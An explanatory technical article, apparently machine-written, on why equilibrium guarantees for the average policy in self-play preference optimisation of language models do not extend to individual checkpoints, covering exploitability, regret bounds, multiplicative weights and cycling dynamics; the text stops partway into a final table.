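# Why equilibrium guarantees for the average policy fall short when language models train by self-play

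## Language models as players in a preference game

Self-play preference optimisation methods fine-tune large language models on comparisons between responses. In each round, the current model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge (a person or a second neural network) compares them in pairs, and a training step makes the winning responses more likely. Researchers describe this procedure as a game between two copies of the model. They aim for an equilibrium, which is a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model. For the simplest algorithms, a theorem shows that the average of all the models produced during training approaches an equilibrium, but a developer normally keeps only one of those models.

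In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each response a score. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's expected reward. The game formulation uses comparisons without scoring individual responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) compares the formulation's two stages with those of RLHF. The first stage uses maximum likelihood to fit a preference model instead of a reward function, and the second looks for a Nash equilibrium instead of an optimal policy.

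### Policies and preference functions

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt x and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one, appends it and repeats until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of these steps:

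π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A policy, written π, is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over complete responses for each prompt. The game treats a whole response as a single move, so the theory does not involve individual tokens. Tokens do matter when computing with a policy. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, too many to store in a table. With a network, one can instead draw samples and compute the probability of a particular response.

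The other ingredient is a preference function P. It takes a prompt and two responses and returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the first response beats the second. The two directions must add up:

P(y beats y′ | x) + P(y′ beats y | x) = 1

A response therefore beats an identical copy of itself with probability one half. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret P as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y to y′. In training, a neural network usually stands in for the human population. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers, then refining it on human comparisons. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters to train language models with 7 and 8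 billion. Any guarantee about the game is relative to P, including any errors P makes about what people prefer.

### Win rates, Nash policies and exploitability

Averaging carries the comparison over from responses to policies. The win rate of π against π′ is the probability that a response from π beats a response from π′, averaged over prompts. The margin is the win rate minus one half:

J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − ½

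A policy that wins 60 per cent of the time has a margin of 0.1, and its opponent has a margin of −0.1. In the preference game, two players each choose a policy and receive its margin as their payoff, so the payoffs sum to zero. The game is symmetric because both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping their choices only flips the sign of J.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a game of this kind has a value v such that the first player has a policy that secures a margin of at least v against any opponent, and the second has a policy that concedes at most v. Because the game is symmetric, exchanging the players turns v into −v, so v must be zero, which is a win rate of one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time, in expectation, against every other policy. If both players adopt this policy, called a Nash policy, neither gains by switching. Swamy, Dann and colleagues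 (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such a symmetric equilibrium always exists. They call the policy a Minimax Winner, a term from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It is also called a von Neumann winner.

Real training stops short of the equilibrium, and exploitability measures by how much. It is the largest margin that any rival can achieve against a policy:

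E(π) = max over π′ of J(π′, π)

The exploitability E(π) is never negative, since a rival identical to π scores zero, and it equals zero exactly when π is a Nash policy. An exploitability of 0.05 means that the strongest rival beats π 55 per cent of the time. Many theorems instead use the duality gap, which is the best margin a rival can win against π minus π's own worst margin against any rival. In a symmetric game these are E(π) and −E(π), so the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

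Two facts make exploitability easier to calculate in small cases. First, a rival's margin is an average over the responses it writes, so no mixture of responses has a higher margin than the best single one, and it is enough to check single responses. Second, a rival can choose its response separately for each prompt, so a policy has zero exploitability overall only if it has zero exploitability on every prompt that can occur. One prompt is therefore enough to show how the game works.

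### Why one score per response cannot express a cycle

RLHF usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which derives every preference probability from a score r:

P(y beats y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′))

Under this formula, y wins more than half the time exactly when its score is higher. Suppose that b usually beats a, c usually beats b, and a usually beats c. The scores would have to satisfy r(b) > r(a), r(c) > r(b) and r(a) > r(c), which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority preferences if and only if they contain no such loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

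Psychologists have long disputed whether individual people hold cyclic preferences, but the case for the game does not depend on the answer, because a group can produce a cycle even when each member is consistent. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three raters. From best to worst, the first ranks the responses c, b, a, the second a, c, b, and the third b, a, c. The first and third raters prefer b to a, the first and second prefer c to b, and the second and third prefer a to c. A rater picked at random therefore holds each of these three preferences with probability two thirds. The game in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) covers such populations, in which every user has a ranking and only the pooled preferences are inconsistent.

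Liu and colleagues show that if at least three raters draw strict rankings at random from a broad class of distributions, the probability of at least one preference cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result depends heavily on the assumption of random rankings. Raters who mostly agree about which answers are correct produce rankings that are far from random, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that methods with a single reward have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Cycles are a greater concern when many responses are of similar quality or when a question divides people by their values.

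If one response beats each of the others by a majority, a policy that always gives that response is a Nash policy, even if the other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that without such a response, every Nash policy must spread its probability over more than one response, and over at least three if there are no ties.

### A game with three responses

The smallest example with this property therefore has three responses to one prompt. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, use the following preferences to compare training algorithms:

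P(b beats a) = 0.9, P(c beats b) = 0.9, P(a beats c) = 0.8

Subtracting one half from each probability gives the margins. Each entry in the table is the margin of the row's response against the column's response.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| b | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| c | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |

Entries on opposite sides of the diagonal sum to zero, as they must in a symmetric zero-sum game. A policy that always answers a loses 90 per cent of the time to one that always answers b. Always answering b loses to always answering c at the same rate, and always answering c loses to always answering a 80 per cent of the time. The exploitabilities of these three policies are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, respectively.

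The Nash policy plays a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. To verify this, compute what each single response earns against that mixture:

- a earns (4 × 0 − 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3) / 11 = 0
- b earns (4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.4) / 11 = 0
- c earns (−4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0) / 11 = 0

No response gains anything, so no mixture does either, and the exploitability is zero. There is no other Nash policy. If the three probabilities are p(a), p(b) and p(c), then b gains nothing only if p(a) ≤ p(c), a only if p(c) ≤ (4/3)p(b), and c only if (4/3)p(b) ≤ p(a). Together, these conditions require p(a) = p(c) = (4/3)p(b), so the proportions must be 4 : 3 : 4. An equal split is slightly exploitable, because c wins 53.3 per cent of the time against it.

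The equilibrium guarantee applies to expected win rates. Mixing responses prevents a rival from gaining an advantage by knowing the policy, but a user who receives a single response from the Nash policy may well get a, which loses to b nine times in ten.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives a different answer. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every response, the fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the average win rate against a randomly drawn candidate. If the candidates are equally common, the Borda scores are 0.47 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.53 for c (counting a half for a response against itself). Maximising the fitted reward without restraint therefore yields a policy that always answers c, which a beats 80 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores also depend on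 which responses the raters compare whenever Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce the preferences. In this game, even the ranking can change. If 60 per cent of the candidates are c and 20 per cent each are a and b, then a comes first with 0.60 and c drops to 0.52.

The example exaggerates how cyclic human preferences are likely to be. A rater with a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "b beats a", "c beats b" and "a beats c", so in a population of such raters the three probabilities sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.6, so at least 60 per cent of the raters would each have to hold all three preferences, which is hard to believe of people. A learned preference model can exceed the limit of 2 because it is a network that compares two texts, and nothing in its design forces its comparisons to be consistent across pairs. The milder cycle from the three raters,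 with probabilities of two-thirds, shows the same qualitative effect, and its equilibrium is an equal split.

### The multiplicative weights update

With three responses one can solve for the equilibrium directly. With 10⁴⁷⁰ one has to approach it by repeated improvement, and the standard rule for this is multiplicative weights. Let πₜ be the policy in round t, and let mₜ(y) be the margin of response y against πₜ. The next policy is

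πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) × exp(η mₜ(y)) / Zₜ

where η is the step size and Zₜ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Responses that beat the current policy gain probability, and responses that lose to it shrink. Wu and colleagues write the rule with the win rate in the exponent in place of the margin. The two versions give the same policy, because the extra one half multiplies every response by the same factor and Zₜ absorbs it.

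Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues begin their simulations of the three-response game with probabilities of 0.2 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.3 for c. Against this policy, a has a margin of −0.11, b of −0.04 and c of +0.14. One step with η = 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.18, 0.48 and 0.34. This moves b and c towards their equilibrium values but moves a away from its own, because b is still common and beats a.

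Summing over all responses to compute Zₜ is infeasible for a real network, so practical methods recast the update as minimising a loss on sampled responses. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) compares two responses at a time so that Zₜ cancels. Liu and colleagues point out in *COMAL* that exactly minimising the IPO loss on pairs from the current policy is one multiplicative weights step. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu and colleagues, fits the change in each response's log-probability to η times its estimated margin and treats log Zₜ as zero, which makes the step approximate. In the worked step above, log Zₜ is about 0.005, so the approximation introduces very little error.

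Wu and colleagues give a convergence theorem for the exact version. If every update is exact for T rounds, with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The average policy is the uniform mixture of all checkpoints, where a checkpoint is the policy after a given round. Each response comes entirely from one checkpoint picked at random.

A mixture of policies can be much harder to exploit than any policy in it. Suppose that, of eleven checkpoints in the three-response game, four always answer a, three always answer b and four always answer c. Their average is exactly the Nash policy, yet each checkpoint loses at least 80 per cent of its comparisons to some fixed response. Multiplicative weights changes the policy more gradually, but its successive policies can still circle the equilibrium without settling on it. After running the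 algorithm for T rounds, a developer deploys one network, usually the last checkpoint. The theorem's guarantee is for the average policy, so it doesn't directly cover that network.

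## How self-play gives a guarantee for the average, and only for the average

The theorem about the average policy comes from online learning, a branch of machine learning theory on repeated decisions under changing conditions. In each round, a learner commits to a policy, sees how well every response would have done, and updates its policy. The theory assumes nothing about where the payoffs come from. An opponent who knows the learner's update rule could even choose them to make the learner do badly. Because no learner can guarantee a high total payoff in that setting, theorists measure its regret, which is how far its total falls short of what the best single policy would have earned over the same rounds.

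In self-play, the payoff of a response in round t is its margin against the current policy πₜ. With sums running over rounds 1 to T, the regret is

Reg(T) = max over π of Σₜ J(π, πₜ) − Σₜ J(πₜ, πₜ)

The comparison policy π stays the same in all T rounds, although we can identify it only after the last round. An algorithm is no-regret if Reg(T) grows more slowly than T for every sequence of payoffs, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights and gradient descent are both no-regret with a suitable step size.

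### From regret to exploitability

When a policy plays against itself, a few lines of algebra connect regret to the equilibrium. A policy beats itself exactly half the time, so J(πₜ, πₜ) = 0 in every round and the second sum disappears:

Reg(T) = max over π of Σₜ J(π, πₜ)

Now write π̄ for the average policy, the uniform mixture of the T checkpoints. Since a win rate is itself an average over responses, a rival's margin against π̄ is the mean of its margins against the T checkpoints:

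J(π, π̄) = (1/T) Σₜ J(π, πₜ)

The sum in the regret is therefore T times the rival's margin against the average policy. Taking the strongest rival on both sides gives

Reg(T) = T × max over π of J(π, π̄) = T × E(π̄)

The exploitability of the average policy therefore equals the regret divided by T. Dividing any upper bound on regret by T gives an upper bound on exploitability, whichever algorithm produced the checkpoints.

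As a quick check, suppose that in the three-response game the first of three successive checkpoints always answers a, the second always b and the third always c. Over the three rounds, response a would have earned 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, response b 0.4 + 0 − 0.4 = 0, and response c −0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.1. The regret is 0.1, or 0.033 per round. The average of these checkpoints is the equal split. Response c wins against it 53.3 per cent of the time, so the average's exploitability is also 0.033.

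The argument is much older than its use on language models. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) used a multiplicative update to obtain a simple proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem and a method for approximately solving a game. *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) gave bounds that hold after any finite number of rounds and against any opponent. In the version with two learners, one produces policies πₜ and the other ρₜ. One learner's gain is the other's loss, so their payoffs cancel when the two regrets are added. Dividing the remaining terms by the number of rounds, T, gives the exploitability of the average policy π̄ plus that of the average policy ρ̄.

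Swamy and colleagues showed that one learner is enough in a preference game. If two learners start from the same policy and use the same update rule, they face identical payoffs in the first round because the game is symmetric. They therefore make identical updates, and by induction they never differ. A developer can train only one copy, which saves the memory a second large model would need and avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

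Their theorem looks slightly different because they measure preferences from −1 to 1. It bounds the duality gap of the average policy by 2Reg(T)/T. On their scale, the regret is twice the one defined above and the duality gap is four times the exploitability, so in the notation used here the theorem becomes 4E(π̄) ≤ 4Reg(T)/T, which is the same result.

### How many rounds the bound requires

A bound on the regret of multiplicative weights follows from the fact that no probability can exceed one. For any single response y, applying the update T times gives

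log(final probability of y) = log π₁(y) + η Σₜ mₜ(y) − Σₜ log Zₜ

The left side is at most zero, so

η Σₜ mₜ(y) ≤ log(1/π₁(y)) + Σₜ log Zₜ

It remains to limit Zₜ, which is the average of exp(η mₜ) over responses drawn from πₜ. The margins lie between −½ and ½, and their average under πₜ is zero, again because a policy ties with itself. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives log Zₜ ≤ η²/8. Take y to be the best reply to the average policy, so that its margins sum to Reg(T), and write D for log(1/π₁(y)). The result is

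Reg(T) ≤ D/η + ηT/8

A larger step size reduces the first term and increases the second. The best compromise is η = √(8D/T), which gives

E(π̄) ≤ √(D/(2T))

D measures how improbable the best reply is under the starting model, in nats (natural-logarithm units). With many prompts, D is the average over prompts. Nobody knows the best reply in advance, so in practice the step size has to be set using an upper estimate of D, and the bound then holds with that estimate in place of D.

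Reaching a target exploitability of E takes T = D/(2E²) rounds with a step size of 4E, so halving the target quadruples the number of rounds.

| Starting point | D (nats) | Target exploitability | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally likely responses | 1.1 | 0.01 | about 5,500 |
| Best reply with starting probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| 10⁴⁷⁰ equally likely responses | 1,082 | 0.05 | about 216,000 |

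A D of 100 is plausible for a language model. It corresponds to a 100-token response to which the starting model assigns a probability of about 0.37 per token. The number of possible responses matters only through its logarithm, which is why the number of rounds in the last row is small enough to imagine.

The calculation with a single response is often too pessimistic for text, because a good answer has many paraphrases. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which fits policy updates by regression, proves a regret bound against an arbitrary rival policy. The proof tracks the rival's Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, from the current policy. In the bound, the rival's divergence from the starting model replaces D. If all the paraphrases of the best reply do equally well and together have a starting probability of one in a million,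 D falls to 13.8, and reaching a target of 0.05 takes about 2,800 rounds.

The number of rounds needed also depends on what the algorithm updates. Swamy and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that runs a separate multiplicative update over the next token after every possible partial response. Stated in terms of exploitability, their bound is 2H√(log V/T), where H is the response length and V is the vocabulary size. With 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, bringing this bound down to 0.05 would take about 173 million rounds, 800 times as many as in the last row of the table.

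Actual training runs have far fewer rounds than any of these figures. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for the average policy that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and reports language model results after up to three iterations. Exploitability can never exceed 0.5, and three rounds give an upper bound of 0.43 even in a game with just three equally likely responses. With D = 100, the bound stays at or above 0.5 through round 200, so until then it doesn't rule out any possible level of exploitability.

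These are upper bounds, and the true exploitability may be much smaller. For example, the equal split in the three-response game has an exploitability of 0.033 before any training. Hoeffding's lemma also allows for margins at the two extremes, whereas most responses from a trained model are close in quality. In the earlier update with η = 1, log Zₜ was about 0.005, well below the lemma's bound of 0.125. A short run may well produce a good average policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so a developer would have to measure the policy's exploitability.

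The 1/√T rate is the best that standard multiplicative weights can guarantee in general. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower bound by Chen and Peng, who constructed a game with two choices per player in which the algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to √T. A modified algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, counts the latest round's payoffs twice, with the second count serving as a forecast of the next round. This keeps the total regret in a zero-sum game below a constant, so the exploitability of the average falls in proportion to 1/T.

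All of this assumes exact updates. With a neural network each update has some error, and Gao and colleagues add a term for it. In margins, the extra term is ½√(10Cε), where ε is the mean squared error of the regression and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any rival to its probability under the distribution that supplies comparison responses. More rounds do not shrink this term. If the rival may be any policy, a single response with a comparison probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ pushes C above 10⁴³, and ε would have to be around 10⁻⁴⁷ to keep the extra term below 0.05. Gao and colleagues point out that this coverage condition is much stronger than the one they need for a single reward, and conjecture that general preferences require it. For real language models, then, the theorem is more useful for explaining why averaging helps than for giving a numerical guarantee.

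Errors in the preference function are easier to handle. Huang and colleagues let the function change from round to round and still get the 1/√T rate, provided that its average distance from the final function also shrinks at that rate. The proof still works because a policy ties with itself under any preference function.

### Why a good average can consist of bad checkpoints

The proof does not limit the exploitability of any one checkpoint. Regret compares the whole sequence with one fixed rival, so a rival that beats half the checkpoints and loses to the other half adds nothing to it. This is why the eleven checkpoints described earlier had zero regret. Rock, paper, scissors is the extreme case. Suppose the first checkpoint always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the cycle then repeats. Every fixed rival wins once, loses once and ties once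 per cycle, so the regret after a complete cycle is zero and the average policy is a Nash policy. Each checkpoint still loses every comparison to the rival that always plays the move that beats it, so its exploitability is 0.5.

The general principle is that the worst-case win rate is a concave function of the policy. Against one fixed rival, the win rate of a mixture is the average of the win rates of its parts. The worst case is the minimum over all rivals, and a rival that faces the mixture must use one strategy against all the parts at once. A rival that faces the parts separately can adapt to each one. In terms of exploitability,

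E(π̄) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ E(πₜ)

This inequality helps anyone who can deploy the average, but not a developer who wants to deploy one checkpoint, because the right side can be as large as 0.5 even when the left side is small.

When learning has a single objective, by contrast, a low average regret means that most checkpoints are good. Suppose that each response has a reward, that R(π) is the expected reward of a policy, and that π* is the policy with the highest R. The regret is then the sum of the shortfalls R(π*) − R(πₜ), none of which can be negative. If the shortfalls average 0.01, at least one checkpoint has a shortfall of 0.01 or less, and at most a tenth of the checkpoints have a shortfall above 0.1. A developer can find a good checkpoint by estimating R for each one on held-out prompts. Picking one at random also works most of the time.

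Gao and colleagues prove that, with a single reward, one of the policies trained by their method is close to the best policy that the data cover. When they extend the method to general preferences, the corresponding theorem applies only to the uniform mixture of the trained policies. They also note that exact updates on a fixed reward never make the policy worse, so the last checkpoint is the best one. A preference game has no counterpart to this steady improvement, because the payoff of each response depends on the current policy and changes after every update.

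Some preference games do behave like a single objective. Suppose that one response y* beats every other response with a margin of at least δ. Its margin against a checkpoint is at least δ times the probability that the checkpoint gives to other responses. These margins are never negative, and they add up to no more than the regret. The probability of the other responses, averaged over checkpoints, is therefore at most Reg(T)/(δT). A rival can gain only when a checkpoint writes one of those other responses, and then by at most one half, so

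(1/T) Σₜ E(πₜ) ≤ Reg(T)/(2δT)

With δ = 0.1 and a regret of 0.01 per round, the checkpoints have an average exploitability of at most 0.05. Large differences between the average and its checkpoints can persist only on prompts where no response has a majority over all the others, or where the leading response's majority is very narrow. Swamy and colleagues prove that under a similar condition the average policy itself improves faster, at a rate close to 1/T. But their bound is also proportional to the number of candidate policies, so it is of little use when the candidates are all possible texts.

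### Choosing a checkpoint by validation

Against one fixed opponent, some checkpoint always does at least as well as the average policy, since the highest of the checkpoints' scores cannot be below their mean. This seems to justify comparing every checkpoint with a reference model on validation prompts and keeping the best one. The theoretical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the mixture of all policies, while the practical version returns whichever policy does best on validation data.

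However, the checkpoint that wins validation depends on the reference model. Suppose three checkpoints in the three-response game always answer a, b and c. If the reference model always answers a, the b checkpoint wins validation with a 90 per cent win rate. Once it is in use, a rival that always answers c beats it 90 per cent of the time. If the reference model always answered b, the developer would have chosen the c checkpoint, which loses 80 per cent of the time to a rival that always answers a. Validation finds the best checkpoint against the reference, which may be enough if the reference represents all the competition that matters. It does not provide the protection against other rivals that the equilibrium was supposed to give.

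Adding opponents to the validation set makes the measurement more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that any checkpoint is good. In rock, paper, scissors, testing against all three moves would show a worst-case win rate of zero for every checkpoint, compared with one half for their average. A tournament among the checkpoints can likewise expose a cycle, but if every checkpoint loses badly to another one, none of them is acceptable.

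Selection would become sound if training used a different opponent. In the proof of the minimax theorem in *Lecture 9*, a set of course notes on zero-sum games and boosting, only one player learns, and the other plays the best reply to the learner's current policy in every round. The learner's margin in round t is then −E(πₜ), so its losses add up to the total exploitability of its checkpoints. The best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least zero, because it can always copy the opponent's average. The regret is therefore at least as large as the summed exploitabilities, and

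(1/T) Σₜ E(πₜ) ≤ Reg(T)/T

When the learner trains against a best reply in each round, at least one checkpoint is as good as the bound, and the opponent's win rate in each round shows which one. In effect, the learner minimises a single objective, exploitability. For a language model, computing a best reply means training a second model to beat the first in every round. Self-play avoids this extra training by using the current policy as its own opponent, but it loses the guarantee for single checkpoints.

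### Drawing one checkpoint and keeping it

A developer might instead pick one of the T checkpoints at random and deploy it permanently. Before the draw, any given rival's expected margin is the mean of its margins against the checkpoints, which equals its margin against the average policy. This is at most E(π̄), so the guarantee appears to carry over.

Deploying one randomly drawn checkpoint preserves the average policy's guarantee only against a rival fixed before the draw, such as a model that a competitor has already released. A rival trained afterwards on samples from the deployed model can exploit the checkpoint that was drawn. Suppose three checkpoints are equally likely to be drawn, and one always plays rock, one paper, and one scissors. The fixed rival then has an expected margin of zero, while the later rival is certain to win. The later rival's expected margin is the average exploitability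 of the checkpoints, which is the right side of the concavity inequality. Drawing a fresh checkpoint for each response removes this advantage, because nobody can predict which checkpoint will write the next response, even with access to all of them.

Even against a fixed rival, the guarantee holds only on average over many draws of a checkpoint, which the developer will never make. Against a model that always plays rock, a single randomly drawn checkpoint always wins, always ties or always loses, each with probability one third. When a model is trained on a single reward, its shortfalls can't be negative, so a small average shortfall means most individual shortfalls are small. Margins against a rival can be negative or positive, so a mean of zero doesn't limit their size.

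Theorists distinguish three notions of convergence for the policies themselves. Best-iterate convergence requires at least one of the policies so far to approach equilibrium, random-iterate convergence concerns the expected gap of a policy drawn at random from them, and last-iterate convergence concerns the final one. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) shows that these can differ sharply for optimistic multiplicative weights. The average policy converges at a rate of 1/T after T rounds, but the paper proves that no random-iterate rate of the form 1/Tᶜ, with c a positive constant, holds across two-player zero-sum games. It also proves a best-iterate rate of T^(−1/6) for games with two choices per player and an equilibrium that mixes both. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes a million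 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many for the average. Whether a polynomial best-iterate rate exists for larger games is an open question.

The last checkpoint would also have the guarantee if the checkpoints converged to a single policy. Their average would then converge to the same policy, which would have to be a Nash policy if the regret per round went to zero. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* contains a similar result for preference games with more than two players, in which gradient ascent, if it converges, reaches a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The paper's finite-time guarantee doesn't assume convergence, but it requires the developer to store a sequence of past policies.

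## Why the single policies circle the equilibrium

Multiplicative weights pushes the policy towards responses that currently beat it. When the equilibrium mixes several responses, these updates do not bring the policy closer to the equilibrium. The reason is clearest with infinitely small steps.

### A distance that stays constant

Take the logarithm of the multiplicative weights update, divide by the step size η and let η shrink to zero. The normaliser drops out, because log Zₜ is of order η² when the average margin is zero. What remains is a differential equation:

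d/dt log π(y) = m(y)

Each response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its current margin. Here t is learning time, so T rounds with step size η cover a time of ηT. Biologists call this equation the replicator dynamics and use it to model natural selection.

Suppose that the game has a Nash policy π* with full support, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. Measure the distance from equilibrium by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π* to the current policy:

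KL(π*‖π) = Σ π*(y) log(π*(y)/π(y))

Only π changes over time, so two lines settle how this distance behaves:

d/dt KL(π*‖π) = −Σ π*(y) m(y) = −J(π*, π)

J(π*, π) = −J(π, π*) = 0

The last equality requires π* to have full support, meaning that it gives every response positive probability. Because π* is a Nash policy, no response has a positive margin against it, and the margins average to zero under π*. With full support, no response can have a negative margin either, so every response, and hence every policy, ties with π*. The divergence therefore stays constant, and a policy that starts away from the equilibrium never gets closer.

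In the three-response game, the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) has a divergence of 0.122 from the Nash policy (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). The policies with that same divergence form a closed curve around the equilibrium, and the learner moves along it. While a is common, b gains, then c overtakes b, and a returns. In each cycle, the probabilities of a and c swing between about 0.16 and 0.61, and that of b between 0.10 and 0.52. Exploitability keeps oscillating between about 0.06 and 0.16, with no downward trend.

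Close to the equilibrium, a lap takes about 30 units of learning time, or 30 rounds with a step size of 1. For the milder cycle, in which each preference has probability two thirds, a lap takes about 65. A run of three rounds at that step size would cover a tenth of a lap or less, too little to show whether the policy is circling.

### Why the average converges anyway

The same differential equation explains why the time average does well. Integrate it from 0 to T, and write π̄ for the average policy over that period. The integral of a response's margins is T times its margin against π̄, so

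J(y, π̄) = (log π_T(y) − log π₀(y)) / T

A response's margin against the average policy is thus its net change in log-probability divided by the elapsed time T. If the log-probabilities stay within fixed limits, all these margins shrink to zero as T grows. A policy is a Nash policy if every response has zero margin against it.

The conserved divergence keeps the log-probabilities bounded. Because KL(π*‖π) is constant, so is the sum Σ π*(y) log(1/π(y)), which equals 1.21 on the orbit described above. Its terms are all nonnegative, so none can exceed the total. Therefore log(1/π(a)) stays below 1.21 × 11/4 ≈ 3.3 and log(1/π(b)) stays below 1.21 × 11/3 ≈ 4.4, and no response's probability can approach zero.

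In the three-response game, every log-probability returns to its starting value after one full lap. Every response therefore has a margin of zero against the lap's average policy, which is exactly the equilibrium, (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). But each individual policy on the lap had an exploitability of at least 0.058.

Because a log-probability cannot rise above zero, the identity also bounds the exploitability of the average by D/T, where D is again log(1/π₀(y)) for the best reply. This is faster than the 1/√T rate for finite rounds. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that a continuous-time learner of this kind has regret per unit of time of order 1/T whatever its opponents do. They also show that such fast regret minimisation does not make play settle down.

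### Poincaré recurrence

With three responses, the policies at a given distance from equilibrium form a curve, and a learner moving along it must return to where it started. With more responses, they form a higher-dimensional surface, on which a policy could conceivably keep moving without revisiting any part, or even stop.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium, the players' policies almost never converge to that equilibrium. From almost every starting point, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, so they cannot converge to an equilibrium that lies elsewhere. The proof uses a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890. Under this theorem, almost every path of a flow comes back near its start if the flow preserves volume and its paths stay within a bounded region.

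Both conditions hold when each policy is described by the differences between its responses' log-probabilities and that of one reference response. The conserved divergence keeps these differences bounded. Learning preserves volume because a player's payoffs depend only on the opponent's policy, so the rate at which a player's differences change does not depend on their current values. A small ball of starting policies may therefore stretch and bend, but it cannot shrink to a point, as it would if all its members converged to the same equilibrium.

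The theorem does not directly cover a single policy that plays itself. Self-play corresponds to two players who start from identical policies, and such starting points make up a set of zero volume among all pairs, which a statement about "almost every" start may exclude. The volume argument can be repeated for one policy, however. A response's margin now does depend on the policy's own probabilities, but if r is the reference response, the feedback terms add up to

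−m(r) + π(r)m(r) + (1 − π(r))m(r) = 0

The flow again preserves volume, and recurrence follows for almost every starting policy.

Recurrence also occurs with many other learning algorithms. Multiplicative weights belongs to a class called Follow the Regularized Leader, in which the learner maximises its accumulated payoff minus a penalty on extreme policies. Gradient descent belongs to the same class but uses a different penalty. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the cycling persists even when each player uses a different penalty. The theorem puts no limit on the time before a return, which could be far longer than any training run in a game with many responses. The result matters to developers because it shows that the policy does not settle.

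### Responses that the equilibrium never uses

Full support is an unrealistic assumption for text, because most possible responses are gibberish and a sensible equilibrium gives them no probability. J(π*, π) is then no longer always zero. The Nash policy has a positive margin whenever π gives probability to responses that lose to it, and the divergence falls at a rate equal to that margin.

Suppose that the three-response game has a fourth response d, which loses to each of the others 90 per cent of the time, and that the starting model writes d half the time and otherwise chooses a, b and c with probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The divergence from the Nash policy starts at 0.122 + log 2 = 0.815. Response d gives a, b and c the same extra margin, so it slows their circling without changing its path. The odds of d are multiplied by e^(−0.4) per unit of time, and after 10 units the policy writes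 d less than 2 per cent of the time. The divergence falls towards 0.122 but no lower, because training removes d without bringing the mix of a, b and c any closer to the Nash policy.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the general version for two players. Play converges to the set of policies that use only responses found in some equilibrium, then keeps moving within that set. Early in a run, the policy can therefore make real and lasting gains, including against a fixed reference model, before its movement becomes mostly circling.

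### Finite steps push the policy outwards

Actual training takes steps of finite size, which makes matters worse. Putting the update into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*‖πₜ) = log Zₜ − η J(π*, πₜ)

With full support, the last term is zero and the divergence changes by log Zₜ. The normaliser Zₜ is an average of exponentials, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least the exponential of the average. Because the average margin is zero, Zₜ is at least exp(0) = 1. It equals 1 only if all the margins are equal, in which case they are all zero and πₜ is already a Nash policy. Otherwise, log Zₜ is positive and the update moves the policy away from the equilibrium.

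The earlier step from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1 shows this in numbers:

| Response | Probability before | Margin | Probability × exp(margin) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
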